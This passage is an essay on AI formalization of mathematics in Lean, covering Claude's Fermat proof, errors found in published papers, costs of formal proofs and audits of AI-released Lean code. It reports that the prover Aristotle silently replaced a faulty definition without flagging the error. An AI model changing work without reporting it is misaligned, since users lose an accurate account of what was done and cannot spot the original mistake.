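Prove2Me's "Proved" label did not guarantee a complete proof, because the platform had compiled each of about 30,000 proofs separately, against the bare statements of the theorems that proof used. This check could miss mistakes in how the proofs connected. For example, if two theorems each relied on the other, both proofs could compile even though neither theorem had been proved. About 25 minutes after the last step, Claude therefore described the theorem in a message to the team as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

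The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems in the final proof outside the platform. The day after, it built them as a single Lean project, which joined the pieces more fully than Flyspeck ever did. The build fails if the final theorem depends on any `sorry` or on an axiom other than Lean's three standard ones. It also derives mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the platform's version. The team then ran the comparator and nanoda, the independently written checker, and both accepted the proof.

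Anthropic emailed Buzzard about the proof, but he took the sender for a crank and only learned the news a week later. He compiled the code himself and ran the comparator. His blog post *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it* (2026) reports that "it checks out". His check shows that the published files do what Anthropic said, though he used the same comparator as Anthropic. The run with nanoda protects better against a kernel bug. There is no sign that the proof exploits flaws in both checkers, as Kumar's did in July, and anyone can examine the code.

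The final statement needs very little checking. It mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so readers do not have to review thousands of definitions like those behind the Liquid Tensor theorem. If Claude had defined modular forms wrongly in the proof, Lean's acceptance would still show that no solution exists. The error would matter to anyone who wanted to use the proof's theorems about modular forms elsewhere.

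This partly explains how the agents got past the obstacle Buzzard had described in April. They had to define modular curves and many other missing objects, but their definitions only had to be good enough for one proof, whereas a library's definitions must suit everyone who builds on them. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude's versions of the famous theorems are restricted and that nobody should cite them as formalizations of the general results. For example, Buzzard's first challenge asked for Mazur's theorem, but Claude proved only the cases it needed.

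### What Buzzard says it changes

Buzzard writes that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the machine proof. He was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was right, and he says that most number theorists were 100% sure. Scholze had considered 99.9% too low for his own theorem, but that theorem was new, while specialists had worked with this proof for thirty years. As far as Buzzard can tell, Claude faithfully followed the early literature and added nothing to it.

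He is excited about what the run shows is possible. If AI agents can formalize thousands of pages in eleven days, he expects people to start formalizing new research as it appears, which would make refereeing much less painful. Some papers in his field rely on results that are "known to the experts", and formalization would show exactly what those results are. He also calls himself paranoid about the state of the literature on the Langlands program, and expects to find out whether he is right to be.

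Fermat's Last Theorem is a favorable case for such predictions. Claude worked from an exposition written after the gap was closed, and one of its authors had helped close the gap. Papers with real gaps would be a different test, because the agents would have to notice that a step fails and then find new mathematics to replace it. The agents corrected false statements during the run, but most of these were their own. The divided-powers episode remains the more direct evidence that formalization can expose faults in published work, and there two human experts understood what the failure in Lean meant and knew enough to repair the argument.

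Buzzard says he still has work to do. Claude went much further than the reduction he had promised, but he had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to mathlib. Claude's files are not ready to be added. The team published them without comments, and according to the project's documentation, nobody has refereed them as mathematics. Mathlib also requires contributors to understand everything an AI writes for them. According to Claude's own assessment, people could write new versions for the library and consult its files as a worked example.

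Perhaps the most important thing Buzzard owes his funders is a document that lets people explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will write one, since the company will probably consider its job done, and Claude did not formalize the modern proof anyway. His design reverses the usual order of a blueprint. It starts with Fermat's Last Theorem and reduces it to two simpler statements: a theorem of Wiles, which the project has to prove, and Mazur's theorem, which it assumes. A reader could then open either statement to see the details behind it, or close it and read on. When Buzzard described this in April 2026, the blueprint software could not yet connect one chapter's graph to the next.

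## Errors that formalization has found in accepted proofs

Roby's missing symbol went unnoticed for almost sixty years, but his theorem was true all along. To judge how typical that is, we need to separate four kinds of error that formalizers report:

1. a misprint, a wrong constant or an overlooked small case;
2. a missing step that is easy to fill;
3. a false lemma, or a false step, in the proof of a true theorem;
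4. a false theorem.

### Wrong constants and small cases

In October 2023 Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at UCLA, was learning Lean by formalizing a paper he had just posted online about averages of n real numbers. Tao (2023) reported a "small (but non-trivial)" bug on its sixth page. The argument there uses the expression

½ log((n − 1)/(n − k − 1)).

When n = 3 and k = 2, the denominator is zero, so the expression is infinite. The argument still worked for n ≥ 8, and Tao could treat smaller values directly if he accepted a worse constant, so he only had to change some numbers. Three days later, he had formalized the repaired version. The formalization also gave him an explicit value for the constant in his main inequality.

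No referee had accepted the paper yet, but a reader who follows the general argument can easily overlook the case n = 3. Most of the errata that Hales and colleagues listed for the published Kepler proof were just as minor.

### Missing steps

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that formalizes whole papers. When tested on a 2026 preprint about infinite sums with irrational values, the system found a gap in the central estimate. The proof needs a stretch of consecutive indices on which a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … satisfies aₙ ≥ eⁿ. It chooses an index R for which a_{R+1} is known to satisfy this bound, takes the last index P before R at which the bound fails, and assumes that the bound holds from P + 1 to R + 1. But the bound may also fail at R. The agents fixed the gap by allowing P to equal R. If the bound fails at R, the stretch is then the single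 index R + 1, where the bound holds.

*Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) formalized results from three papers published in 1974, 2002 and 2005. The 2005 paper, by Jaroslav Hančl and Pavel Rucki, appeared in a refereed journal, but its proof of one theorem contained a slight mistake. Hančl and Rucki suggested a fix by email.

Errors of this kind are hard to count because projects use different definitions of a gap. In another of the LeanMarathon runs, an AI agent classified 32 defects and attributed 26 to the formalization, which had drifted from the paper. It attributed the other six to the paper, but these included steps that the paper had only compressed. One was a "routine calculation" that took about 14 lemmas in Lean, and another was the phrase "an induction gives", which took 22. An expert might accept both as written. The mathematicians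 whom Inglis and colleagues surveyed disagreed about how much an author may take for granted.

The counts also depend on the software. An earlier version of LeanMarathon raised 137 issues while formalizing the preprint on irrational sums, and the redesigned version raised 16.

### False steps under true theorems

Sébastien Gouëzel found a false step in a 2013 paper by Vladimir Shchur while building an Isabelle library on *hyperbolic spaces*, in which all triangles are thin. The Morse lemma says that in such a space, a roughly straight path stays close to the shortest path between its endpoints, however long the path is. The distance between the two paths is at most Kλ²(C + δ), where λ and C measure how far the path may depart from being straight, δ measures how thin the triangles are, and K is a constant. Shchur's paper gave K ≈ 37,723.

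Gouëzel and Shchur (2018), in *A corrected quantitative version of the Morse lemma*, trace the problem to one line:

Σ e^(−Xᵢ)(Xᵢ₋₁ − Xᵢ) ≤ ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) dt,

where the numbers X₀, X₁, X₂, … decrease. Each term on the left is the area of a rectangle that stands on the interval from Xᵢ to Xᵢ₋₁. Its height is the value of e^(−t) at the left end of that interval, where the curve is highest, so the rectangle covers more area than the curve does. The sum can therefore be larger than the integral. With only X₀ = 2 and X₁ = 0, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.

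The correction keeps Shchur's strategy but needs a new, more involved argument at the broken step. Gouëzel checked the whole new proof in Isabelle, and K fell to 92, partly because the proof assistant let him tighten one estimate and see at once whether another part of the proof broke. The Journal of Functional Analysis accepted Gouëzel and Shchur's correction in February 2019.

A more recent case is still unsettled. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to formalize main theorems from seven papers, five of them from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. One of the STOC papers, by Pham (2025), compares two ways of covering a family of sets. An ordinary cover either includes a set or leaves it out, while a fractional cover may include half of a set, for example. Roughly, the theorem says that if there is a fractional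 cover by small sets with low total weight, there is also an ordinary cover with low total weight.

The proof counts certain objects using a map that is supposed to reach all of them, and Lemma 2.6 is supposed to guarantee that it does. The system found a counterexample to the lemma and verified it by computer, and an expert confirmed the gap. The map can miss some objects, so the count can come out wrong. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues stress that the theorem may still be true. They added the bound that depended on the count as an axiom and formalized the rest of the proof. Whether the theorem is true remains open until someone proves that bound or refutes the theorem.

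### A false theorem

The clearest example of a false theorem concerns the two-Higgs-doublet model, a popular extension of the standard theory of particle physics. The model's *potential* gives the energy of each configuration of the Higgs fields, and it is *stable* if the energy never falls below some fixed number. In 2006, Maniatis and three colleagues published a condition for stability that became a standard reference. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) shows that the condition is not sufficient and that Theorem 1 of the 2006 paper, which restates it, is false.

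We can write the potential as

V = K₀·J₂(k) + K₀²·J₄(k),

where K₀ > 0 measures the overall size of the fields and k is a vector of length at most 1, which I'll call the direction. The 2006 condition is that for every k, either J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0. This does put a floor under the energy in each direction. When J₄ is positive, the squared term wins as K₀ grows, and if J₂ is negative the lowest value of V is −J₂²/(4J₄). But the floor may be lower in some directions than in others, and the condition does not prevent the floors from sinking without limit.

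Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². It meets the condition because J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, and k₂ must then be 0, since k has length at most 1. For k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) with a small angle θ, J₂ is about −θ and J₄ is about θ⁴/4, so the floor is about −1/θ². It is near −100 when θ = 0.1 and near −10,000 when θ = 0.01, so no single floor works for all directions. Scholze had to guard against the same confusion about the order of "for every" and "there exists".

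Tooby-Smith checked the counterexample in Lean and proved a correct condition, which requires a single number c ≥ 0 such that, for every k, J₄ ≥ 0 and, whenever J₂ is negative, J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄. This condition is harder to use because it requires finding c. He expects the error to have little effect on later work, since the old condition fails only on the boundary between stable and unstable potentials and many physicists look only at the K₀² term. Still, he had picked the paper because it looked easy to formalize and unlikely to be wrong, and it was one of the first research-level physics papers that anyone had tried to formalize.

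None of the formalizations of pure mathematics described so far refuted the main theorem of an accepted paper. Voevodsky and Kapranov did publish a false main theorem in 1989, but Simpson found the counterexample without a proof assistant.

Six errors in published papers can be compared directly:

| Paper | What was wrong | Years in print before discovery (at most) | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
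| Roby, 1965 | Misquoted theorem in the proof of a lemma | 59 | True |
| Hančl and Rucki, 2005 | Slight mistake in a proof | 16 | True |
| Hales and Ferguson, 2006 | Incomplete argument in the main estimate | 3 | True |
| Maniatis and colleagues, 2006 | Condition too weak to guarantee stability | 20 | False |
| Shchur, 2013 | Inequality in the wrong direction | 5 | True, with a better constant |
| Pham, 2025 | False lemma | 1 | Unsettled |

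### Errors that never reach the record

The table can't give an error rate, because it leaves out papers in which formalization found no mistakes. People are also probably more likely to write about a formalization that finds a mistake than one that confirms the proof.

Other biases make errors look rarer or milder than they are. AI systems can repair a proof without reporting the error. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) began with a draft proof by ChatGPT. Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, formalized all the results. The human authors noticed a gap in the draft only afterwards, which confused them because the formal proof was complete. When they translated the Lean code back into prose, they found that Aristotle had replaced a faulty definition with one that worked. If they had not reread the draft, nobody would have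 recorded an error.

Authors also use formalization to fix mistakes before publication. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes an author asking GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize a paper drafted with AI. On the second day, the formalization revealed gaps in two cases of the argument that several independent AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. This is good evidence that formalization catches errors that informal checking misses, but it doesn't show how many such errors are already in print.

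The most serious bias comes from projects that fail. A formalization will stall if the published proof has a hole that nobody can fill, but formalizations also stall for many other reasons. The earlier version of LeanMarathon spent about twelve days on the preprint on irrational sums and proved none of its four target theorems, while the redesigned version proved all four from the same paper. A stalled attempt is therefore weak evidence against a paper, and people who give up may have nothing definite to report. The errors that become known are mostly those that somebody could repair or turn into a counterexample.

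### One hundred theorems

A list fixed in advance avoids some of these problems, because nobody can drop an awkward item without others noticing. Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 well-known theorems has been a benchmark for proof assistants for about twenty years. Fermat's Last Theorem was the last item, as Buzzard noted on his blog, Xena. All 100 theorems now have formal proofs, so none of them was false.

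Suppose that the 100 theorems were a random sample from a literature in which a fraction p of theorems are false. The chance of drawing no false theorem would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

If more than about 3% of the literature were false, a sample of this size would contain no false results less than one time in twenty. When n random trials produce no failures, 3/n is an approximate upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

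This kind of reasoning is sound when the sample is random. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues drew 32 problems at random from a benchmark of 672, and their system solved them all. They concluded with 95% confidence that it would solve at least 91.3% of the whole benchmark. The rule of three gives a similar bound of 90.6%.

But the 3% bound can't be carried over to ordinary papers, because Wiedijk's list consists of famous theorems, not a random sample. It includes the irrationality of √2, which mathematicians have proved in many ways over more than two thousand years. If, say, one famous theorem in 10,000 were false, a list of 100 would contain no false ones about 99% of the time, whether the error rate among ordinary papers was 0% or 50%.

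It also applies to theorems but not to their first published proofs, because a formalizer may work from a later, repaired version, as Claude did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

*Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) provides a second list, the 156 numbered results in seven chapters of a standard textbook. An AI system formalized all of them in 24 days. The rule of three, which applies when no errors are found, puts an upper bound of about 2% on the error rate, but again only for material that many teachers and students have already worked through.

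Many of the best-known formal proofs provide little evidence of how reliable the first published proofs were, because they started from versions that other mathematicians had already reworked and simplified. Georges Gonthier led two such projects, which formalized the four-color theorem and the odd order theorem, a deep result about finite groups.

### Sound results, or unchecked fields?

The main results of four of the six papers in the table survived, and Shchur's theorem came out stronger. This supports a reassuring reading, that published mathematics is careless in its details but sound in its results. Mathematicians usually have several reasons to believe a theorem besides the printed proof, such as examples, related results and applications. When an author knows why a theorem ought to be true, mistakes in the proof can often be fixed.

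A more worrying explanation is that formalizers haven't reached the weak areas yet. They tend to work where the library already has the definitions and the proofs are clear. In *The Annals Challenge* (Xena, August 2026), Buzzard reports that his team stated in Lean 50 recent theorems from the Annals of Mathematics. The team had managed to state the results of only about 20% of the papers published there since 2020. Many of the remaining papers use concepts that are very hard to define in Lean, and it seems unlikely that they are exactly as reliable as the papers whose results the team stated.

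Kontorovich (2025) writes in *The Shape of Math To Come* that proofs in his field, analytic number theory, run to scores of pages and combine many lemmas, each valid only within a narrow range, and that one wrong minus sign can ruin the main result. Yet in September 2025 he could not even state in a proof assistant most of the theorems that interested him. Buzzard has similar worries about the Langlands program.

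Another reason for caution is that experts can overlook small counterexamples for a long time. In a group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. Alexander Grothendieck asked about sixty years ago whether the same holds for *group schemes*, which are groups described by polynomial equations. Buzzard recounts in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that he once spent a week on the question. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample of order 4, and the Lean file that proves it has only 1,076 lines. The question was open, so the counterexample did not refute an accepted theorem, but people have less reason to look for counterexamples to a theorem that has a published proof.

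The evidence so far seems to favor the reassuring reading for theorems that many people have used and reproved, but to reveal very little about other theorems. The STOC papers are closer to ordinary research, and one of the five had a false lemma. Even if those five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such an error would run from below 1% to about 70%.

Better data would come from a random sample of accepted papers, drawn separately from fields with much formalization and fields with little, and from widely used papers and rarely read ones. Researchers would publish the list before starting and report every outcome, including abandoned attempts. For each paper, they would record what failed, whether the fault lay in the paper or the formalization, and whether the repair needed a new idea. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes software that already does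 part of this. It points out each gap to the paper's author, suggests a repair, and produces Lean code and a report of what changed.

If the literature's results are sound, such a study should find many proofs that need repair but hardly any false theorems, even in neglected fields. If those fields are weak, false theorems and lemmas that nobody can repair should cluster there. If 300 random papers from one field contained no false main theorem, the rule of three would put the rate in that field below about 1%. At a true rate of 5%, the sample would contain about 15 false theorems. Abandoned attempts would weaken either conclusion because some of those theorems could be false, so the researchers would have to settle nearly every paper with a proof or a counterexample.

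## What formal certainty costs in human effort, and how AI changed the price

Formalizing a single hard proof could once occupy a team for a decade, so few people would have proposed formalizing 300 randomly chosen papers. AI has since cut the time for some projects from years to days.

| Project | Who did the work | Duration | Money | Lines of code | Computing time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
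| Kepler conjecture (Flyspeck) | 22 authors, about 20 work-years | 2003–2014 | – | 500,000 | About 5,000 processor-hours for the inequalities |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | About 15 people | 19 months | – | Over 77,000 | – |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Buzzard) | Buzzard and collaborators | 5 years planned | £1 million | Unfinished | – |
| Combinatorics textbook (Meta) | 30,000 agent runs | 1 week | About $100,000 | 130,000 | – |
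| Unit distance counterexample (OpenAI's Sol) | One person steering a model | About 3 weeks | – | 1.2 million | – |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Claude) | Dozens of agents | 11 days | Estimated below | 13 million | 5 h 52 min on 96 cores |
| Vinogradov's theorem (Claude) | Agents on three subscriptions | 3 days | Three Claude Max plans | – | – |

The figure of 20 work-years is Hales's estimate. He and his colleagues call Flyspeck roughly similar in size and complexity to the formalization of the odd order theorem. Processor-hours are a loose measure, because a second check of the Flyspeck inequalities on different machines took 9,370, compared with 5,000 for the first.

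### Where the human effort went

A team first has to formalize whatever background the library lacks. In *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, Brasca (2022) counts 24,780 definitions, theorems and other declarations behind the Liquid Tensor Experiment's final theorem. Lean and mathlib supplied more than three quarters of them. Even so, over 32,000 of the project's 77,000 lines went into a folder of general results that belonged in mathlib but were not there yet. The team at first tried to add such results to mathlib while working on the proof, but found it impossible to do both.

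The Flyspeck team reduced this work by formalizing fewer concepts. It did without matrices and integration on curved surfaces, and proved the theorem that a closed curve divides the plane in two only for the special case it needed. This saved time but made the lemmas less useful to others.

Finding a known result also takes time. In HOL Light, a user must usually cite a theorem by name, and Hales writes that searching for theorems takes up much of the time spent writing a formal proof. He recorded about ten thousand of his own searches. In a typical one, he entered the pattern `a cross (b + c)` to find the rule for the cross product of a vector with a sum.

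Hales also spent months reworking the inequalities until an ordinary program could prove them all in about ten hours. The formal check then took about 500 times as long, even after Alexey Solovyev had optimized it heavily, for instance by storing multiplication tables as theorems that the software could look up. Some code was not redesigned in time, and Hales had to verify a HOL Light translation of an Isabelle translation of another translation of an old Java program, which he calls "a very unpleasant experience". He concludes that nobody should verify code that was not written with verification in mind.

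A finished formal proof still needs upkeep, because the library beneath it changes. One of Brasca's examples concerns multiplying the polynomial 1 + X by 3. We can add three copies of it or multiply each coefficient by 3. The answers are equal, but mathlib had defined the two operations separately, so Lean could be left with the goal

3·(1 + X) = 3·(1 + X)

and fail to see that the two sides were the same. Sébastien Gouëzel's fix changed 117 files and made some other proofs slower, so those needed repair too. A project can avoid such changes by staying on an old version of mathlib, but then it cannot use anything new and becomes harder to update later. The Liquid Tensor team once waited six months, and Brasca says that the update was very difficult.

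### The length of a formal proof

The *de Bruijn factor* compares the length of a formal proof with that of the informal text it renders:

de Bruijn factor = length of formal text / length of informal text.

It takes its name from Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who designed one of the first languages for computer-checked proofs. We can compute it for the textbook in the table. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, describe how agents running Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus turned about 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics into 130,000 lines of Lean. If a printed page holds about 40 lines, the factor is

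130,000 / (500 × 40) = 6.5.

The factor can be much higher for research papers. The company Math, Inc. turned 40 pages of articles on sphere packing into 200,000 lines of formal text, a factor of about 125 by the same method. Research articles cite background results that a textbook would mostly explain, and the formal text must supply any that mathlib lacks.

Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 10.5 million lines, excluding automatically generated boilerplate. That makes it about 1,700 times as long as the 154-page exposition Claude followed, but only about 90 to 130 times as long as the full argument, which takes 2,000 to 3,000 pages. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of declarations that appear elsewhere in the project, so lines of code are a poor measure of how much mathematics a project contains.

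### The price in 2026

The speed of AI formalization surprised even Buzzard. In May 2026 ChatGPT disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The counterexample relies on class field theory, a part of number theory whose proofs run to more than 100 pages. Buzzard recalls in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that formalizing the global half of that theory had seemed like a fantasy in 2025. On 26 June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided the company's model Sol to a complete formal proof of the counterexample. According to Buzzard, Sol wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks, while mathlib's 2.3 million lines had taken nine years.

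Seven weeks later, Claude's agents were writing that much Lean in an average day of the Fermat run. Anthropic reports that they produced about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that language models generate. It does not give a cost, and the model was internal, so any figure has to be estimated from other models' prices.

Gloeckle and colleagues put the output tokens of the textbook run at $14,000 for 561 million, or about $25 per million. At that price, Claude's output would have cost about $150,000. But agents read far more than they write, because they go back over files and earlier messages at every step. Output made up only about 14% of the textbook's estimated $100,000 bill. If the Fermat run had the same proportions, the total would be

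6,000 million × ($100,000 / 561 million) ≈ $1.1 million.

*EconCSLib* (2026), Nikhil Garg's account of formalizing economics and computation papers, gives a second basis for the estimate. The project used 69 million output tokens and about 22.7 billion input tokens, which would have cost about $16,400 at the listed price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The same calculation gives about $1.4 million for Fermat. Anthropic runs its own models and presumably paid less than a customer would. Buzzard wondered on Xena whether the company had spent more than his £1 million, but these estimates are too rough to answer that.

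Smaller projects can cost much less. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude Max plans to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days. Chen and colleagues report four projects completed on Prove2Me in one to two and a half weeks each, for between $200 and $600 in subscriptions. One of them, based on a textbook about bandit algorithms, cost $400 and came to 151,000 lines, more than Meta's combinatorics project.

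Pricing explains part of this gap. Garg's tokens came with a subscription that normally costs $200 a month, so he did not pay $16,400 either. The Prove2Me projects also used newer models, and Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of better models from that of their platform.

Formalization can still be expensive when the system has to find the proof itself, which is harder than formalizing a well-explained argument. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues mention a system that solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, but one of them cost $1,000 to solve.

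At the combinatorics textbook's price of about $200 a page, formalizing 300 papers of 30 pages each would cost $1.8 million. A large research program could afford that, but the estimate holds only if mathlib already contains the background the papers need. Gloeckle and colleagues chose their textbook partly because mathlib contained what it needed. They estimate that formalizers would need to cover 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks just to state most modern research theorems. At $100,000 each, this would cost $100 million to $1 billion, although they think better organization alone could make such runs three to ten times cheaper.

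### The work left for people

As formal proofs take less effort to write, the remaining human work, some of which is reading, makes up more of the total effort. Buzzard needed less than five minutes to check the counterexample to Grothendieck's question about group schemes because its statement used only concepts from mathlib. Reading takes much longer when a project has many main theorems and defines its own concepts. Garg's agents and Lean had finished their part for his papers, but he writes that the "expensive" part, in which a person confirms that the statements match the papers, was still to come.

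Chen and colleagues try to limit the work of reviewing by deciding in advance what people must read. Whoever starts a project on Prove2Me has to confirm its goal, the definitions behind it and the main intermediate results, one at a time. Agents can add thousands of other lemmas that nobody reviews. This keeps the reading manageable for a single theorem but helps less with a library.

More code takes more work to maintain. According to Anthropic, moving Claude's Fermat proof to a newer version of Lean and mathlib changed 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of those needed individual repair. Shared files also need reviewers. In 2022, when mathlib had 25 maintainers, Brasca counted more than 500 proposed changes waiting in its queue. By mid-2026, over 2,600 were waiting. If code becomes easier to write, the queue will grow unless reviewing becomes easier too.

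A formal proof may also leave people with little idea of why a theorem is true. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard writes that the deepest AI proofs have typically come with a poorly written paper or none, and perhaps a Lean proof. Readers can then be extremely confident in the result but have "little clue as to where the ideas came from". He cites Scholze's example of elliptic curves with record ranks. A curve's rank measures how many independent rational points it has. Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun explained their rank 29 curve geometrically, but the later curves of ranks 30 and 31 came only with equations.

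Pagel (2026) writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a four-page note in November 2026 and published 17 million lines of Lean the same day. Someone who wanted to learn from such a proof would still need a readable account of its ideas.

### Could machines do this work too?

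AI agents already do some of the upkeep. The repairs to the Fermat files were finished within about two weeks of the run, so agents almost certainly made most of them. Agents are well suited to repairing proofs that an update has broken, because the statement stays the same and Lean checks whether the repair works. Upkeep therefore seems the easiest of the remaining human tasks to hand over, at least for code that nobody else builds on.

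Agents can also help people read Lean statements. On Prove2Me, an agent is given only the Lean statement and translates it back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the result with the source. In an example about products of whole numbers, the agent pointed out that the Lean statement did not require n to be at least 3, so it also covered n = 0. The person does not need to know Lean but has to judge whether such a difference matters.

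Meta's textbook project went further and gave agents most of the reviewing. The agents that compared the formal mathematics with the book produced only about 8% of the output tokens. Gloeckle and colleagues spot-checked important statements and found the quality generally high. But the reviewing agents let through two different incorrect definitions of the Bender–Knuth involution, an operation that rearranges entries in a table of numbers. Other agents proved the lemmas that held for the wrong definitions and left counterexamples to those that didn't, but none of them traced the false lemmas back to the definitions.

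*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science (2026)* describes a similar mistake. To prove that every object has some property, a logician may prove it for an object c, as long as nothing has been assumed about c in particular. The first formal version of this rule left out that condition, which would let us assume that c is red and conclude that everything is red. Lean accepted the faulty rule. The project requires agents to compare each finished theorem with the textbook, which can reveal this kind of omission.

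So machines can probably take over much of the reading, if somebody measures how often they miss such errors. A person still has to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted, although this may take only minutes for a famous problem.

Understanding a proof is harder to delegate to AI, because people would still have to spend time learning from an explanation even if an AI system wrote a good one. Prove2Me already requires agents to describe each proof in ordinary language, but Chen and colleagues call extracting insight from machine-written proofs an open problem. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a committee of senior mathematicians that includes three Fields Medalists, suggested in September 2026 that AI companies help pay for this work when they release new results.

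## Audits of formal proofs written by AI: does the check cover the paper?

The Lean code that AI companies often release with a paper may not prove the paper's main theorem, though a reader may assume that Lean has checked the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. Buzzard reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) that in about 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that the company released the papers while some formalizations were still incomplete.

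He advises people to ask whether the formal statement in AI-written Lean code matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether the proof is valid. If all four answers are yes, the theorem is true, but the argument in the paper could still be wrong.

### Agreeing on the statement

Some misstatements can be noticed because they are false, so attempts to prove them fail. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n ≥ 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean allows the statement to be written but will not accept a proof of it.

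Longer definitions are harder to judge. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He writes on Xena that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning works for a definition that describes the wrong group, because the real sporadic group would then be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the proof can't rule out a definition that is too broad, because adding groups to the list weakens the theorem without making it false.

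It is safer if experts write the formal statement before anyone looks for a formal proof. Buzzard's set of 50 statements from the Annals of Mathematics does this for recent research. His team wrote many of the necessary definitions and, as Xena reports, got them accepted into mathlib, where other people review them. In *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements*, its description of the project, the funder Renaissance Philanthropy expects hundreds of such statements and presents them as targets for AI systems. A system that proves one of them cannot choose a convenient definition for the statement, and the comparator can confirm that it proved the agreed theorem. But most recent Annals papers are still out of reach, some because even stating the result requires objects such as the Fukaya category of a symplectic manifold.

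### The Riemann hypothesis: a proof without a paper

For the Riemann hypothesis, mathlib already had a statement that experts had vetted. It concerns the zeta function ζ, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In mathlib's version, for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

The condition s ≠ 1 is needed because ζ has no value at 1, whereas a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

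When Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026, there was no paper to compare with the code. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that his attempts to get a readable text from Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, which he did not share. Mathematicians could therefore check only whether the code proved the theorem, and they answered that question in about a day.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks Sutherland ran at MIT. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. His mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the library. He also exported the proof as about 62 gigabytes of plain data, which other checkers could read without running any of the original code. The independent checker nanoda accepted the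 export in 28 minutes. Another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes and separately confirmed that the theorems matched the agreed statements. Older versions of con-leche and a third checker, con-ron, gave no verdict because they did not support one type of definition in the proof. Sutherland recorded those runs as "declined" because the programs had not found anything wrong.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code. The proof checkers con-leche and con-ron also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. That is a stronger defence than users had in July, when Lean's kernel and nanoda both wrongly accepted the same file.

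On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines instead of 17 million. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted this version. He has also drafted a readable guide to the original proof, with help from several AI systems. The 265-page draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Lean's check does not cover the guide, so one of the thirteen could be false as written even though the corresponding step in Lean is sound.

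### One theorem, two proofs

OpenAI published a paper and Lean code for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a solution can blow up, or become infinite in finite time. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) dates the announcement to 8 September 2026. OpenAI describes the code as a formalization of the paper's results.

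Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared parts of the two and argue that the code does not verify the paper's proof. They first show the problem with a small example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

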